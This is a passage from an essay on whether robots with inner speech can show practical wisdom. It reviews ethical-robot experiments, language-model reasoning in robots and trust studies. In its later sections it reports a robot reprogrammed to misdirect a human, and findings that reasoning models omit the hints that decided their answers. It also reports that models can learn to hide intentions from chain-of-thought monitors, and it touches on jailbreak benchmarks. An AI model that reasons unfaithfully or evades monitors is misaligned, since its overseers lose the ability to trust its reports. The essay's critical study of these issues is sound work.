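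However, the engine evaluates one action at a time. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, used formal verification to confirm that a model of the engine chooses actions that keep people from harm when it can. They also acknowledge that the engine cannot detect when an action will lead to a situation in which every option is unethical. Suppose the robot lays twelve steak knives before anyone sits down. Laying each knife is harmless, but once Mrs Keane arrives, the robot has to give her a steak knife or visibly leave her without one. The carer avoids this choice by laying butter knives for everyone beforehand.

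A robot can also use good predictions for bad ends. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) had a robot assist a "human" who had to choose between two buttons. Only the robot knew which one won a reward. The ethical version pointed to the right button whenever the "human" headed for the wrong one. Changing a single line of code made the robot take the reward for itself. Another change to the same line made it direct the "human" to the wrong button, though it gained nothing by doing so.

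This is cleverness in Aristotle's sense, because one line of code sets the goal and the rest provides the skill to reach it. The hostile robot predicted what the "human" would do just as well as the helpful one did. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that the risk of tampering raises serious doubts about letting robots such as driverless cars make ethical decisions. They admit that someone could also hack a robot without explicit ethics, but think it would be harder to turn into a weapon.

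Later designs address some of these problems. Chella sees the need to build models of the robot and the world as the weakness of Winfield's approach, and in 2014 the researchers did have to program the world model in advance. *K-PWM* (2026) explains that engineers now also use world models that learn to predict how each action a robot is considering may change its surroundings. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) argues that earlier ethical robots may adapt poorly to changing conditions. For robot arms, it proposes combining learned estimates of ethical risk with formal checks.

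*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) proposes judging a robot's behaviour over time by keeping a running total, called "mechanical guilt", of its departures from acceptable conduct. This could matter a good deal in a nursing home, where refusing Mrs Keane a knife once may be sensible, but refusing her at every meal for a month would change how she lives. Someone still has to decide what counts as a departure, because a total that includes only injuries would leave out the humiliation of that month.

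### Virtue by feedback

According to Robohub, engineers can build a robot that estimates consequences, but it is much harder to see how they would build one that follows virtue ethics. In *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, Stenseke (2022) tried to do this in a computer simulation. In a tragedy of the commons, everyone does what is best for themselves and everyone ends up worse off.

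A hundred agents live on an island with no food. Food grows on one of four surrounding islands, and its location changes every four days. Each day, every agent crosses a bridge to look for food, with a 10 per cent chance of falling into the water. Agents can ask one another where the food is, call for help if they fall in, and beg for food. An agent that receives a request can tell the truth or lie, attempt a rescue or ignore the call, and give food or keep it. Helping brings no immediate benefit and can leave the helper worse off, but any agent may need help later.

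Each agent has three virtues, honesty, courage and generosity, each represented by a number between −1 and +1. Following Aristotle, Stenseke treats a virtue as a mean between two extremes, so −1 for courage is cowardice and +1 is recklessness. When an agent falls into the water, the program gives the current a random strength *s* between −1 and +1, and another agent attempts a rescue only if its courage is greater than *s*. If the rescue fails, both drown.

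The best level of courage follows from the rules. If the program draws its random numbers evenly, a rescue succeeds with probability (1 − *s*)/2, which saves one life. It fails with probability (1 + *s*)/2, which costs the rescuer's life as well. The expected gain is therefore

> (1 − *s*)/2 − (1 + *s*)/2 = −*s*

A rescue is worth attempting only when *s* is below zero, so the ideal courage is 0, halfway between the extremes. A reckless agent, which always attempts the rescue, causes on average as many deaths as it prevents.

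The agents have to find this balance through feedback. After each response, the program checks whether the agent has done well by its own standard and adjusts the relevant virtue by 0.1. Selfish agents do well by keeping their food and staying out of the water. Others do well by receiving praise and avoiding blame, and others still have a mix of selfish and selfless goals. In some runs, agents can also copy the virtues of a more successful agent with the same standard. New agents replace those that die, and usually start with the average of two other agents' virtues. Stenseke ran each version ten times for 1,000 days. He divides his death rates by five to fit his graphs, so the figures below are multiplied by five to give average deaths per day.

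| What counted as doing well | Learning from own feedback only | Also copying successful agents |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish goals | 15.2 | 20.4 |
| Praise and blame | 11.1 | 11.4 |
| Mixed selfish and selfless goals | 9.2 | 9.0 |
| No standard and no learning | 12.3 | – |

Learning helped only when the agents had a good standard to learn from. Selfish agents did worse than agents that learned nothing, and worse still when they copied the most successful among them. Agents that learned from praise did only slightly better than those that learned nothing. Stenseke attributes this partly to praise encouraging agents to sacrifice themselves. Agents that earn praise for every rescue attempt will jump in however strong the current is.

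A care robot that learned from praise might have a similar problem. Mrs Keane would thank it for the steak knife, or for the clever helper's lie about the wash. At supper she only put down her fork, which a robot listening for blame could easily miss. It would do better to learn from how much she eats over a week, but it might then learn to coax her into eating when she isn't hungry.

Stenseke calls the part of the program that adjusts the virtues "phronetic" and takes practical wisdom to mean broadly what agents learn from experience, which is much less than Aristotle meant. The program sends each kind of request to only one virtue, so honesty and generosity never conflict, and Stenseke acknowledges leaving out such conflicts. But Mrs Keane's request calls for both kindness and caution, and most of the carer's difficulty is in reconciling them.

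Stenseke denies that his agents merely follow rules. He may be right about large neural networks, but each virtue in his simulation is one number that the program compares with a threshold. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) also study agents that learn to make moral choices. They think it is difficult and risky to define ethical constraints in advance from any single type of morality.

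### Noticing, inventing, weighing and learning

LIDA is the most useful of these systems for noticing what matters, because it has a mechanism for selecting what deserves attention and ties that mechanism to feelings. A process that connected Mrs Keane's expression with shame could interrupt an otherwise smooth decision. The Bristol robots had no such mechanism and did not need one, since the researchers gave them the hole's location. Stenseke's agents receive each situation already sorted, so they can treat a cry for help only as a matter of courage, whereas the carer has to work out for herself that a request for a knife might be about dignity.

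None of the designs is good at finding options that nobody listed. The Bristol robots came closest, because they tried out floor positions that no programmer had individually chosen. They could do this because a floor is easy to divide into a grid. A carer's options at lunch, such as having the kitchen cut up everyone's meat or sitting down next to Mrs Keane, can't be laid out that way. Wallach and colleagues expect creative proposals to appear under pressure but do not explain where they would come from. Stenseke's agents always have two possible responses, the same restriction that Vogler criticises in psychological research.

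LIDA and the consequence engine weigh considerations differently. In LIDA, an objection's strength can reflect years of experience, but that strength would be hard to explain. People can inspect the engine's scores, so a nurse could complain that the robot rates a small cut as worse than a ruined supper. But somebody has to choose those scores in advance, and how much a small cut matters depends on who is hurt and what sort of week she has had.

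Only Stenseke's agents learned anything in the trials described here. The Bristol robot was no better at rescues on its thirty-third run than on its first. LIDA should learn by comparing expected results with actual ones, so if Mrs Keane left her fish uneaten after getting the butter knife, the robot would be less likely to offer her a butter knife next time. That might be the wrong lesson, because she may have left the fish because she dislikes it.

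The three approaches are compatible. Wallach and colleagues already give LIDA a kind of imagination, which they illustrate with an architect who pictures different floor plans to save as many trees as possible. A robot could propose the butter knife, simulate the meal, and adjust its habits based on how the real meal went. To do this well, it would need to know far more about food, old age and embarrassment than anyone had managed to write into these systems by hand.

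## Inner speech written by a language model

Roboticists now use language models to write robots' inner speech. These models supply much of the knowledge that designers could not write into earlier robots by hand. Their training text contains a great deal about fish, dementia and embarrassment at the dinner table. Someone who describes Mrs Keane's lunch to a current model may well get the butter knife as a suggestion, though nobody programmed it to give that answer.

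Pepper's 2021 program retrieved each sentence from a stored set, while a language model builds new sentences a word or part of a word at a time. The model gives every possible next word a score, and its chance of choosing a word is proportional to *e*^(score/*T*), where *T* is a setting called temperature. ACT-R uses a formula of the same form to choose between rules. A word that scores one point more than another is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen at a temperature of 1, but about 150 times as likely at 0.2. Robot builders usually keep the temperature of inner speech low so that the robot reasons similarly each time.

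The idea goes back to *Inner Monologue* (2022), in which Huang and colleagues at Google had a language model plan the actions of robots, including one in a kitchen. The model wrote the next step in words, such as picking up a can, and a separate program moved the arm. Other programs added sentences to the same text, reporting whether the step had worked and which objects were in view. The robot could also ask a person a question and add the answer. If the can slipped, the text recorded the failure, and the model could write the step again or choose another. When the experimenters interfered, the kitchen robot finished its tasks more often than one that planned without this feedback.

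As in Pepper's silent trials, the comparison robot lacked information as well as inner speech. The experiment shows, unsurprisingly, that a robot does better when it is told that it has dropped the can. The advance was that a general-purpose language model could use this feedback without a programmer writing a rule for each mishap. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of the field, describes a wider move from "static dialogue trees" to robots that accept spoken corrections while they work and ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous.

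### Is the request complete?

In *A Social Robot with Inner Speech for Dietary Guidance*, researchers from Palermo and Genoa used the language model LLaMA 3 to turn the robot Pepper into a dietary adviser. If a carer asks, for example, whether Mrs Keane can have the fish pie, one module identifies the type of request and the names in it. The inner speech module then writes notes on whether these details are enough. If they are, another module looks up the pie and Mrs Keane's allergies in a database; otherwise, Pepper asks for the missing details. For whole meals, a conventional logic program chooses dishes that together come within 10 per cent of the person's nutritional targets. The inner speech therefore controls whether the robot goes ahead, but does not choose the food.

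Writing the notes took about a second, and answering a complete question about a dish took 5.6 seconds. To test whether people could understand the notes, the researchers showed 14 participants a total of 21 samples without the original requests. Participants had to say what the robot was trying to do, which details it needed and whether the user had supplied them. They scored 2.81 out of 3 on average. The sample with the lowest score, 2.00, came from a conversation in which the user changed the subject halfway through.

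*Factored Reasoning with Inner Speech and Persistent Memory for Evidence-Grounded Human–Robot Interaction* (Belcamino, Kilina and colleagues, 2026) develops this prototype into a system called JANUS. Its inner speech module reads each request and returns one of four decisions: proceed, ask for clarification, switch to another subject, or reject. When somebody asks how many carbohydrates are in tiramisu, the module finds that the request names a dish, the only detail this task requires. It returns "proceed", with a note that the answer has to come from the database. Another module writes the database query, and the outer speech module turns the result into a reply.

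JANUS also has a memory that lasts between conversations. It keeps the latest exchanges, a short list of stable facts about the user, and an archive that it can search by similarity of meaning. If someone had told it about Mrs Keane's thumb, it could still have that information at lunch the next day. But JANUS searches the archive only if a language model first judges that the recent exchanges and the short list are not enough. A request for a knife looks simple, so the model might judge that no search is needed, and JANUS would then not retrieve the record of the accident from the archive.

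In tests of the separate modules, the inner speech module correctly decided whether to proceed in all 40 cases, though this is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7 per cent. The task was also fairly modest, because "proceed" means that the robot has the details it needs, and an ordinary program could check a form for missing details. If someone extended JANUS to laying tables, "a steak knife for Mrs Keane, at her usual place" would count as a complete request, whether or not it was wise to give her the knife.

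Belcamino and colleagues then asked people to rate 90 pieces of text from JANUS, with six people rating each piece on scales from 1 to 5. Inner speech scored 3.89 for clarity and 3.61 for helping readers understand the robot's behaviour, while outer speech scored 4.53 and 4.37. Seven language models that rated the same texts scored inner speech higher for clarity, at 4.42, so they are a poor substitute for human readers here. Belcamino and colleagues conclude that a robot should have one text for controlling its decisions and another for talking to people. In the 2021 experiment, the same sentences were supposed to do both. The human ratings also weaken the case for letting people hear inner speech, because a robot can compose a clearer explanation for them.

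Both studies show that a language model can write usable notes and that people can mostly follow them. But neither study compared the adviser with a version that had no inner speech, so they don't show whether the notes improve the advice.

### An annoyed robot

Some recent robots produce inner speech without a language model. In *Towards robot affective appraisal linking inner speech and emotion*, Pipitone, Corvaia and Chella (2026) had robots use inner speech to arrive at an emotion, with sentences that a program assembled from stored labels. The designers wrote part of this speech by hand, and they name language models as a possible next step. By "emotion" they mean a state that the robot computes and announces, and they do not claim that the robot feels anything.

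In the main example, Pepper's partner tells it in a harsh voice to put the bread plate where the water glass belongs. The request starts a loop of inner speech like the one from 2021. The robot says that a rule is being broken and that this makes a bad outcome 90 per cent likely. It then notes that its battery and motors are in good order, lowers the figure to 70 per cent, and adds, "Voice harsh. Little noise."

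From these facts the program calculates how pleasant the situation is. It starts with the change in the likelihood of a bad outcome, *x*, which is 0.7 here. A second number, *k*, describes the surroundings. Noise lowers it, and so does an unfriendly face or voice, which gives −0.5 + 0 − 1 = −1.5. Two formulas then estimate how far the robot can control the situation and how unstable the situation is:

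> control = −1/(|*k*|*x*) + *x*²
>
> instability = |*k*|*x*

The program subtracts instability from control, then adds terms for whether the outcome is desirable, how far the plate is from its proper place and whether there is still a chance to move it, for a total of −1.8. The robot combines this total with the state of its battery and motors, then announces that it is annoyed. The speech changes only this announcement, because the emotion doesn't affect where the plate goes.

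Under the formulas, the harsh voice leaves the robot in a better mood than a neutral voice would, although Pipitone and colleagues describe it as helping to annoy the robot, as a listener would naturally suppose. With a neutral voice, *k* would be −0.5 and the total would fall to about −3.0, which means a worse mood. This happens because the formulas ignore the sign of *k*, and a larger value raises control more than it raises instability. In a silent room with a neutral partner, *k* is zero and the first formula breaks down. Until somebody repairs the formulas, the robot's remark about the voice misleads people about why it is annoyed.

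In one of two evaluations, Pipitone and colleagues compared the model with questionnaire data on how healthy adults' judgements of a stressful episode change between its start and its middle. The model's average error was 0.83, against 1.13 for an older model called EMA. However, people's judgements hardly changed over that period, so a program that always predicted no change would have an error of only 0.32 by the same measure.

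Fifty-four students in Palermo also saw seven scenes and had to pick the robot's emotion in each from a list of five. About 80 per cent chose the one the model had produced, but the design has the robot name its emotion aloud, so the students may only have needed to listen. Among those who chose correctly, 68 per cent thought the emotion suited the scene and 10 per cent thought it did not. Most of the others left the question blank.

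### Robots that reason before they move

The advisers from Palermo mostly talk and move little. For robots that do physical work, the main current approach is the vision-language-action model, a single network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. In September 2025 Google DeepMind released one, Gemini Robotics 1.5, that writes out reasoning before it acts. When told to sort laundry by colour, it first writes that white clothes go in the white bin and other colours in the black one. It then writes the next step, such as picking up the red sweater, and may add a detail of the movement, such as pulling the sweater closer.

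In July 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced control of the whole body "from feet to fingertips". On the same day, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presented a companion model that is better at understanding video, using software tools and coordinating several robots. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) reported gains in dexterity, reliability and safety for the latest release. The system picked and packed parts with 96 per cent success in a trial at Mercedes-Benz, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026).

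Google DeepMind also gives its robots written safety rules. In 2024 its AutoRT system, which sent robots round office buildings to collect training data, had a "robot constitution" partly inspired by Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. A language model proposed tasks for the robots, and the constitution ruled out any that involved people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. These rules were sensible for robots practising in an office. In a nursing home, they would stop a robot from giving Mrs Keane a steak knife, but they would also stop it from helping her in any other way, because every such task involves a person.

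Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed less crude rules in *Generating Robot Constitutions and Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). A program drafted the rules from pictures of real scenes and hospital injury reports, then amended them when they were too blunt. An amended rule might forbid handing over knives except to someone who can use them safely. The team tested the rules on the ASIMOV benchmark, a collection of questions about what a robot should and should not do. With the best set of generated rules, a model agreed with people's judgements 84.3 per cent of the time, more often than with human-written rules or no rules.

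This is roughly what McDowell would have predicted. Whoever applies the rule "someone who can use them safely" still has the hard part to do, which is to look at Mrs Keane's hands and judge whether she can. A language model can at least attempt this, whereas the program with the etiquette chart could not. The rules no longer have to cover every case, because the model can take some account of what they are for.

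Unlike the earlier tests in the series, the newest, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, measures how well a model resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make it break its own rules. Google DeepMind released it with Gemini Robotics 2.5. EconoTimes reports a resistance of 99.5 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. Resistance to jailbreaks matters a great deal for a robot with arms, but it is not a measure of good judgement, because a robot that refused every request would resist every jailbreak and still leave Mrs Keane without lunch.

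None of these scores measures how much the written reasoning contributes. The best evidence on that comes from chatbots. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to recall the text of their safety rules and reason about it before answering. The models became harder to jailbreak and also refused fewer harmless requests. A model that had only become more cautious would have refused more of them, so reasoning in words seems to help a model tell a harmful request from one that only looks harmful, as a carer must tell a dangerous knife from a blunt one. But the training taught the rules and the reasoning together, so the improvement is not due to reasoning alone. To measure how much reasoning contributes in a robot, researchers would have to test the same model with the same rules and scenes, with and without written reasoning.

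### What decided the answer?

A language model's reasoning trace is the text it writes before its answer or action. A trace is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer or action. A trace can be sensible and lead to the right answer without being faithful, just as the carer talked of dignity but had simply used the open drawer.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' reasoning traces mention what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. In the other cases, the models usually argued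 for the new answer as if they had worked it out from the question. The traces that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

In another experiment, the team trained a model by rewarding it for choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The model learned to follow the hint on more than 99 per cent of questions. In most versions of the experiment, it mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

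These were models from early 2025, and the researchers planted the hints to expose omissions in their reasoning. The problem seems smaller in more ordinary conditions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), by Arcuschin and colleagues, used pairs of questions such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong once, and if it does so consistently, with a plausible argument each time, something other than the argument is producing the answer. GPT-4o mini showed this pattern on 13 per cent of pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it reasoned at length, showed it on only 0.04 per cent. This is compatible with the earlier results for Claude, because a model can answer such pairs consistently and still fail to mention a hint it followed, such as a professor's opinion.

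For a care robot, the planted hints are the more worrying case, because similar hints are common in a nursing home. The robot's instructions might mention that the manager dislikes complaints, or that steak knives take longer to wash. Suppose the robot lays butter knives and writes that nobody should feel singled out. If it would have laid steak knives without the remark about washing, its trace omits the deciding factor. That factor matters to residents when lunch is lamb chops, because the robot might still lay butter knives to reduce washing.

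Belcamino and colleagues recognise this danger. They argue that when a single step produces both the decision and the explanation, the explanation may be a fluent rationalisation. JANUS therefore uses separate modules for the two, and whatever the robot tells people should have support in its memory or in the database. This "faithfulness constraint", as they call it, is a useful safeguard against invented facts, but it doesn't ensure that the robot gives its actual reasons. JANUS could correctly tell a carer that fish pie suits Mrs Keane's diet when it had suggested the pie because it came first in the list.

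Inner speech can also sound more like deliberation than it is because of its style. *MIRROR* (2025) describes a conversational system in which one component writes a running first-person narrative, in sentences that begin "I understand that the user has...". The designers chose this form because they expected it to keep the system coherent, which is a reasonable hypothesis. But the system writes "I understand" because its designers asked for the first person, so the phrase is no evidence that it understands anything.

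### An incomplete trace can still guide action

A defender of inner speech can accept all this and reply that an incomplete trace can still play a part in deliberation. People's explanations of their own behaviour also leave things out, and we still think they deliberate. On this view, deliberation depends on whether the words help determine what the robot does next.

*Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes, 2026) describes MIMIC, a system that learns from recordings of people doing a task. A model that can interpret images first describes the different ways people did it. MIMIC then learns to produce similar descriptions, as inner speech, from what has just happened, and to choose its movements based on both that speech and the scene. It updates the speech at regular intervals and acts on it in between. A designer can also supply the first description to steer the robot's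 behavior without further training.

Trivedi and colleagues tested MIMIC on robot-arm tasks and in a cooperative cooking game, where its partners were programs that imitate human players. MIMIC matched human behaviour more closely than other systems that learn by imitation, often had a higher success rate on the arm tasks, and scored higher with its partners in the game. Changing the inner speech changes the behaviour, so the speech is a cause of what the robot does. However, MIMIC uses this speech as a list of numbers that stands for a sentence, so a person who reads the sentence may not learn from it what the robot's movements depend on.

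Whether a model needs its written reasoning also depends on the difficulty of the task. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning that computes it. A model that can answer at once can write almost anything in its trace. When a problem has too many steps to do at once, the model has to use the text as working memory, so the steps tend to appear there. The researchers found that models could learn to hide their intentions even then, but only with considerable help, such as detailed instructions.

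Choosing between two knives at lunch takes one step, so the robot could easily decide first and write its reasons afterwards. Its trace would be more trustworthy for a plan that had to fit together the menu, twelve residents and the evening shift. But the decisions that most need practical wisdom are often short ones that depend almost entirely on noticing the look on Mrs Keane's face, and we learn least from the trace about how the robot made those.

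Staff at a nursing home could test whether the robot's trace affects what it does. If the robot has written "It's fish today, so nobody needs a sharp knife", they could change "fish" to "lamb chops", change nothing else, and let the robot continue. If it still lays butter knives, the sentence probably had no effect. If it stops and asks the kitchen to cut up the meat, the sentence was influencing its choice. They could then remove the remark about washing steak knives from its instructions and run the same lunch again, to see whether that remark had also influenced the robot, even though the robot never mentioned it in the trace.

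## What hearing a robot's inner speech does to people

In their 2021 experiment, Pipitone and Chella hoped that Pepper would do its job better by talking to itself. Interest has since moved towards the listener. Sullins (2023), in *Ethical Implications of Robot Inner Speech*, describes a robot's inner dialogue as "an additional process that is added for the user's benefit" more than for the robot's.

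In the spring of 2023, Sullins was exploring how to test machines for aspects of artificial phronesis by extending their inner speech. By October he was testing for the "perceived presence" of such aspects between a user and a robot, and he reported that hearing the robot helped users reason morally. A machine needs much less ability to meet this second standard. Because the meaning of Pepper's sentences makes no difference to how it lays the table, it is hard to argue that they make Pepper wise, but they could still help make Mrs Keane's carer wise.

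The carer could benefit in several ways. She might trust the robot more. She and the robot might together give Mrs Keane a better lunch, in line with Chella and colleagues' expectation that teams will produce more ethical outcomes when the machine shares its reasoning. Or she might become wiser herself and handle lunch better even when the robot is away. If she overhears Pepper in time to stop a mistake, Mrs Keane has a better lunch even if the carer learns nothing. Trust can even make things worse if the robot is wrong and the carer believes it, so it matters that Chella and colleagues write of "warranted ethical trust" and not just trust.

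Most of the group's experiments since 2021 have measured people's responses, though Pipitone and colleagues returned to studying the robot's own wisdom in 2026.

### Two versions of Pepper

Geraci and colleagues suggested, before anyone had tested the idea, that people might trust a machine more if it talked to itself. *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Human Trust and Anthropomorphism* (Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues, 2023) reports the best test so far. Fifty-one people, mostly engineering and psychology students in Palermo, set a table with the robot Pepper. None had met a robot before. Because of the pandemic, the table was shown on a tablet, and participants could drag the cutlery into place themselves or choose a request for Pepper from a list.

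Both versions of Pepper spoke to the participant, but only one also talked to itself. The 60-trial experiment lacked this comparison because its silent robot could not ask its partner anything.

To give everyone the same experience, the researchers wrote all the sentences in advance. Each event on the tablet had a number, and the program looked up the sentence stored under that number, then the one that followed it. Suppose a participant called Bill asks for the knife on the left of the plate. Pepper says to itself that Bill either doesn't know the rule or is testing it, then asks him whether he really wants to break it. If he says yes, Pepper tells itself that it doesn't want to disappoint him, and moves the knife. If he says no, Pepper puts the knife on the right and tells itself that knives are dangerous but can't hurt a robot. It makes these asides in an altered voice, standing still,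 with its lights in rainbow colours.

Participants rated the robot on questionnaires before and after the session, about two weeks apart.

| | With inner speech (33 people) | Without inner speech (18 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, out of 100 | 65.6, rising to 74.5 | 67.8, rising to 76.4 |
| Animacy (how alive it seems), out of 5 | 3.20, rising to 3.76 | 3.46, rising to 3.51 |
| Perceived intelligence, out of 5 | 3.89, rising to 4.18 | 4.16, falling to 4.02 |

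Trust rose by 8.9 points in one group and 8.6 in the other. The *p*-value for the difference was 0.94, which means that if inner speech had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this big 94 per cent of the time. How often participants talked to themselves in everyday life also made no difference.

The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. Individual changes varied so much that the result is compatible with inner speech raising trust by about 7 points or lowering it by about 6. Pipitone and colleagues suggest that the novelty of meeting Pepper may have hidden a slight difference between the versions. They also point out that participants had nothing at stake if a fork was misplaced. Both are reasonable explanations for why the study might have missed an effect, but they are not evidence that one exists.

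Inner speech seemed to make people see Pepper as livelier and more intelligent (*p* = 0.02 and 0.04, respectively), but these results are weaker than they look. The study compared the groups on six measures, and a standard correction for six comparisons would require a *p*-value below about 0.008. Many people in the control group also dropped out after the first questionnaire, so the groups were no longer the ones random assignment had produced. The 18 who remained were on average five years younger than the other group, and 13 were men. They also started with a higher opinion of Pepper, which accounts for about half of the difference between the groups in how much animacy scores changed.

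Still, the effect is believable. Pepper's outer speech was formal, while its asides were chatty and sometimes sarcastic, and a robot that makes sarcastic remarks in a second voice will probably seem livelier whatever it is talking about. The researchers could have tested whether the self-talk itself mattered by adding a condition in which Pepper made the same remarks directly to the participant.

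If people do find the talking robot more intelligent, that impression could mislead them. Both versions worked from the same etiquette chart, so neither was better at laying a table. A carer who thinks a robot is clever because it talks to itself may check its work less often. Pipitone and colleagues warn that people misuse a robot or stop using it when their trust does not match what it can do.

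### What later papers say about trust

Two years earlier, the same group had reported a rise in trust in *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Trust and Anthropomorphic Cues in Human-Robot Cooperation* (Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues, 2021). The average trust score of 27 people rose from 65.7 to 68.9 after they laid the virtual table with the talking Pepper. The pandemic had delayed the recruitment of a control group, so the researchers said they could not tell whether the inner speech had raised trust or whether meeting the robot was enough. The 2023 control group suggests that meeting the robot was enough.

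The size of the increase is also puzzling. It was 3.2 points among the 27 people in 2021 and 8.9 among the 33 in 2023, although the group's other average ratings hardly changed. The study was still under way in 2021, so the 33 probably included the original 27. If so, the six newcomers would need an average trust score above 99 out of 100 after the session to produce the 2023 average. The researchers may have scored the second questionnaire differently, which would not affect the comparison between the groups if they scored both the same way.

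Later publications nevertheless present the effect on trust as established. *The Thinking Robot inspires practical wisdom in Humans*, the group's general-audience account of its dementia-care research, says that people tend to trust the robot more because it is no longer a "black box". In 2026 Pipitone and colleagues again wrote that inner speech enhances trust. *The robot and the nurse prepare for surgery* (Pipitone, Cataldo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on surgical training, cites the uncontrolled 2021 study for this claim, and cites the controlled study only for the point that low stakes may have influenced the results.

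In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), participants had to decide whether to believe a family healthcare robot or a person whose memory it contradicted. The study varied how transparent and how sociable the robot was across four conditions, and measured five aspects of trust, including whether people found the robot reliable, competent and ethical. None of the five differed significantly between conditions. This evidence is indirect because the robot's transparency did not involve inner speech, but it gives some reason to doubt that people will trust a robot more just because it explains itself.

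### Laying out the scissors

If inner speech did not affect trust because nothing was at stake, a riskier task might give a different result. Pipitone and colleagues took up this possibility in the surgical paper. Before an operation, a nurse lays out the instruments on a table beside the surgeon, with those needed first closest to the operating bed. Pepper taught this layout on a tablet, as practice for vascular surgery.

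When a learner picked up a pair of suture scissors, Pepper would tell itself that they belong to the middle phase of the operation, that they cut sutures, and that they go in the second row at the fourth point. It then added other sentences, such as one explaining what stitches are for. When the learner put the scissors down, Pepper commented on whether they were in the right place. In a second session, on a different operation, Pepper said nothing to itself, but it would answer a question or place an instrument if asked.

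Two people took part, a vascular surgeon and someone with no medical background. Afterwards they rated the sessions on scales from 0 to 5. Both gave the robot with inner speech 4 for trust and the robot without it 3. For reassurance, both gave 4 with inner speech and 2 without. The novice rated the learning at 4 with inner speech and 2 without, while the surgeon, who presumably had less to learn, gave 4 and 3.

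Pipitone and colleagues call this a pilot and do not claim that it is statistically robust. Two participants were enough to show that the tablet takes some getting used to, which both reported, but a larger sample would not have fixed the design. The talking session always came first, so novelty could have favoured it. The questions were also leading, since participants were asked how far they agreed that they had trusted the robot more, felt safer and learned better in the first session. One question about transparency asked whether they had been better able to hear the robot's thoughts in that session, which was the only one where it spoke them aloud.

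The more serious difficulty is that the robot's inner speech also gave learners useful information. In the first session, Pepper volunteered the name, purpose and position of each instrument and told learners when they had made a mistake, while in the second they had to ask. Most people would learn more from a teacher who volunteered such information, whether the teacher was talking to them or to himself. The test at the end was meant to make participants aware of what they knew, and the researchers did not use it to compare what they had learned in the two sessions.

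A better experiment might well show that Pepper is a good teacher of surgical layouts. But we would still learn little from it about practical wisdom, because a chart can show exactly where the suture scissors go. In Aristotle's terms, knowing such a layout is closer to craft.

### A place for a resident with Alzheimer's

The nursing-home study is more directly about practical wisdom. In 2025 Pipitone and colleagues had people care for a "suffering person" in a virtual game alongside a robot. *The Thinking Robot inspires practical wisdom in Humans* describes the setting as an important lunch in a nursing home. The participant set the place of a resident with Alzheimer's disease, while the robot set a place for another guest with no special needs. The robot talked to itself in one group but not in the other.

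This is a sensible way to study people's judgement because it leaves the hard decision to the person. The robot does not lay the resident's place or tell the participant how to do it, so any effect its remarks have comes from changing what the participant notices or thinks about.

After the session, both groups filled in a questionnaire. *The Thinking Robot inspires practical wisdom in Humans* reports that the group with the talking robot showed more awareness of suitable choices and more empathy with the resident, even without caregiving experience. They also felt free to express their thoughts and worries because the robot did not judge them. Chella wrote in 2023 that early results suggested the same. The 2025 abstract calls the findings preliminary and promising.

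The results are promising but not conclusive. Participants answered the questionnaire only after the session, so the comparison depends on the groups having been alike beforehand. That can't be taken for granted, since the groups in the trust study differed in their opinion of Pepper before they had met it. Participants may also have worked out what the researchers wanted, because someone who has just heard a robot reason about a resident's care will know that a questionnaire about the resident is meant to measure sympathy. Observing what participants later did at a real lunch would provide more convincing evidence.

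### A lesson or a reminder?

Suppose a trainee in such a study is laying Mrs Keane's place and hears the robot say to itself, "This knife is sharp. Somebody could get hurt." She swaps the steak knife for a butter knife. She may have begun to look at the table as a good carer would, or she may have forgotten about the knife until the robot reminded her, which a note on the tray could have done as well.

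A reminder can help a carer, because much of her skill lies in noticing things and she may miss something when she is tired. But when the robot supplies the relevant fact, someone else has already judged it relevant. In a scripted robot, the scriptwriter made that judgment, so the practical wisdom belongs to the writer if the trainee acts well only when she hears the sentence.

To tell a lesson from a reminder, researchers would need more than a silent robot for comparison. They could divide trainees into four groups:

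| What the robot says | What a good result in this group would suggest |
|---|---|
| It talks to itself about the knife | Something about the speech helps |
| It tells the trainee the same facts directly | The facts help, and self-talk is unnecessary |
| It talks to itself for as long about the napkins | A talking robot makes people more attentive |
| It says nothing | The trainees knew what to do already |

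The second group is the important one because comparing it with the people who overheard the robot shows whether hearing another party work through a problem has value beyond the information it passes on.

Even then, all the trainees should lay another table afterwards, without the robot and in different circumstances. Lunch might be lamb chops, and Mrs Keane's hands might be steady. A trainee who has learned only that people with dementia shouldn't have sharp knives will lay a butter knife again, and Mrs Keane won't be able to cut her meat. A trainee who has learned to ask what is for lunch may think of having the kitchen cut up everyone's chops. The second trainee has learned some judgement, but a questionnaire about empathy might not distinguish her from the first.

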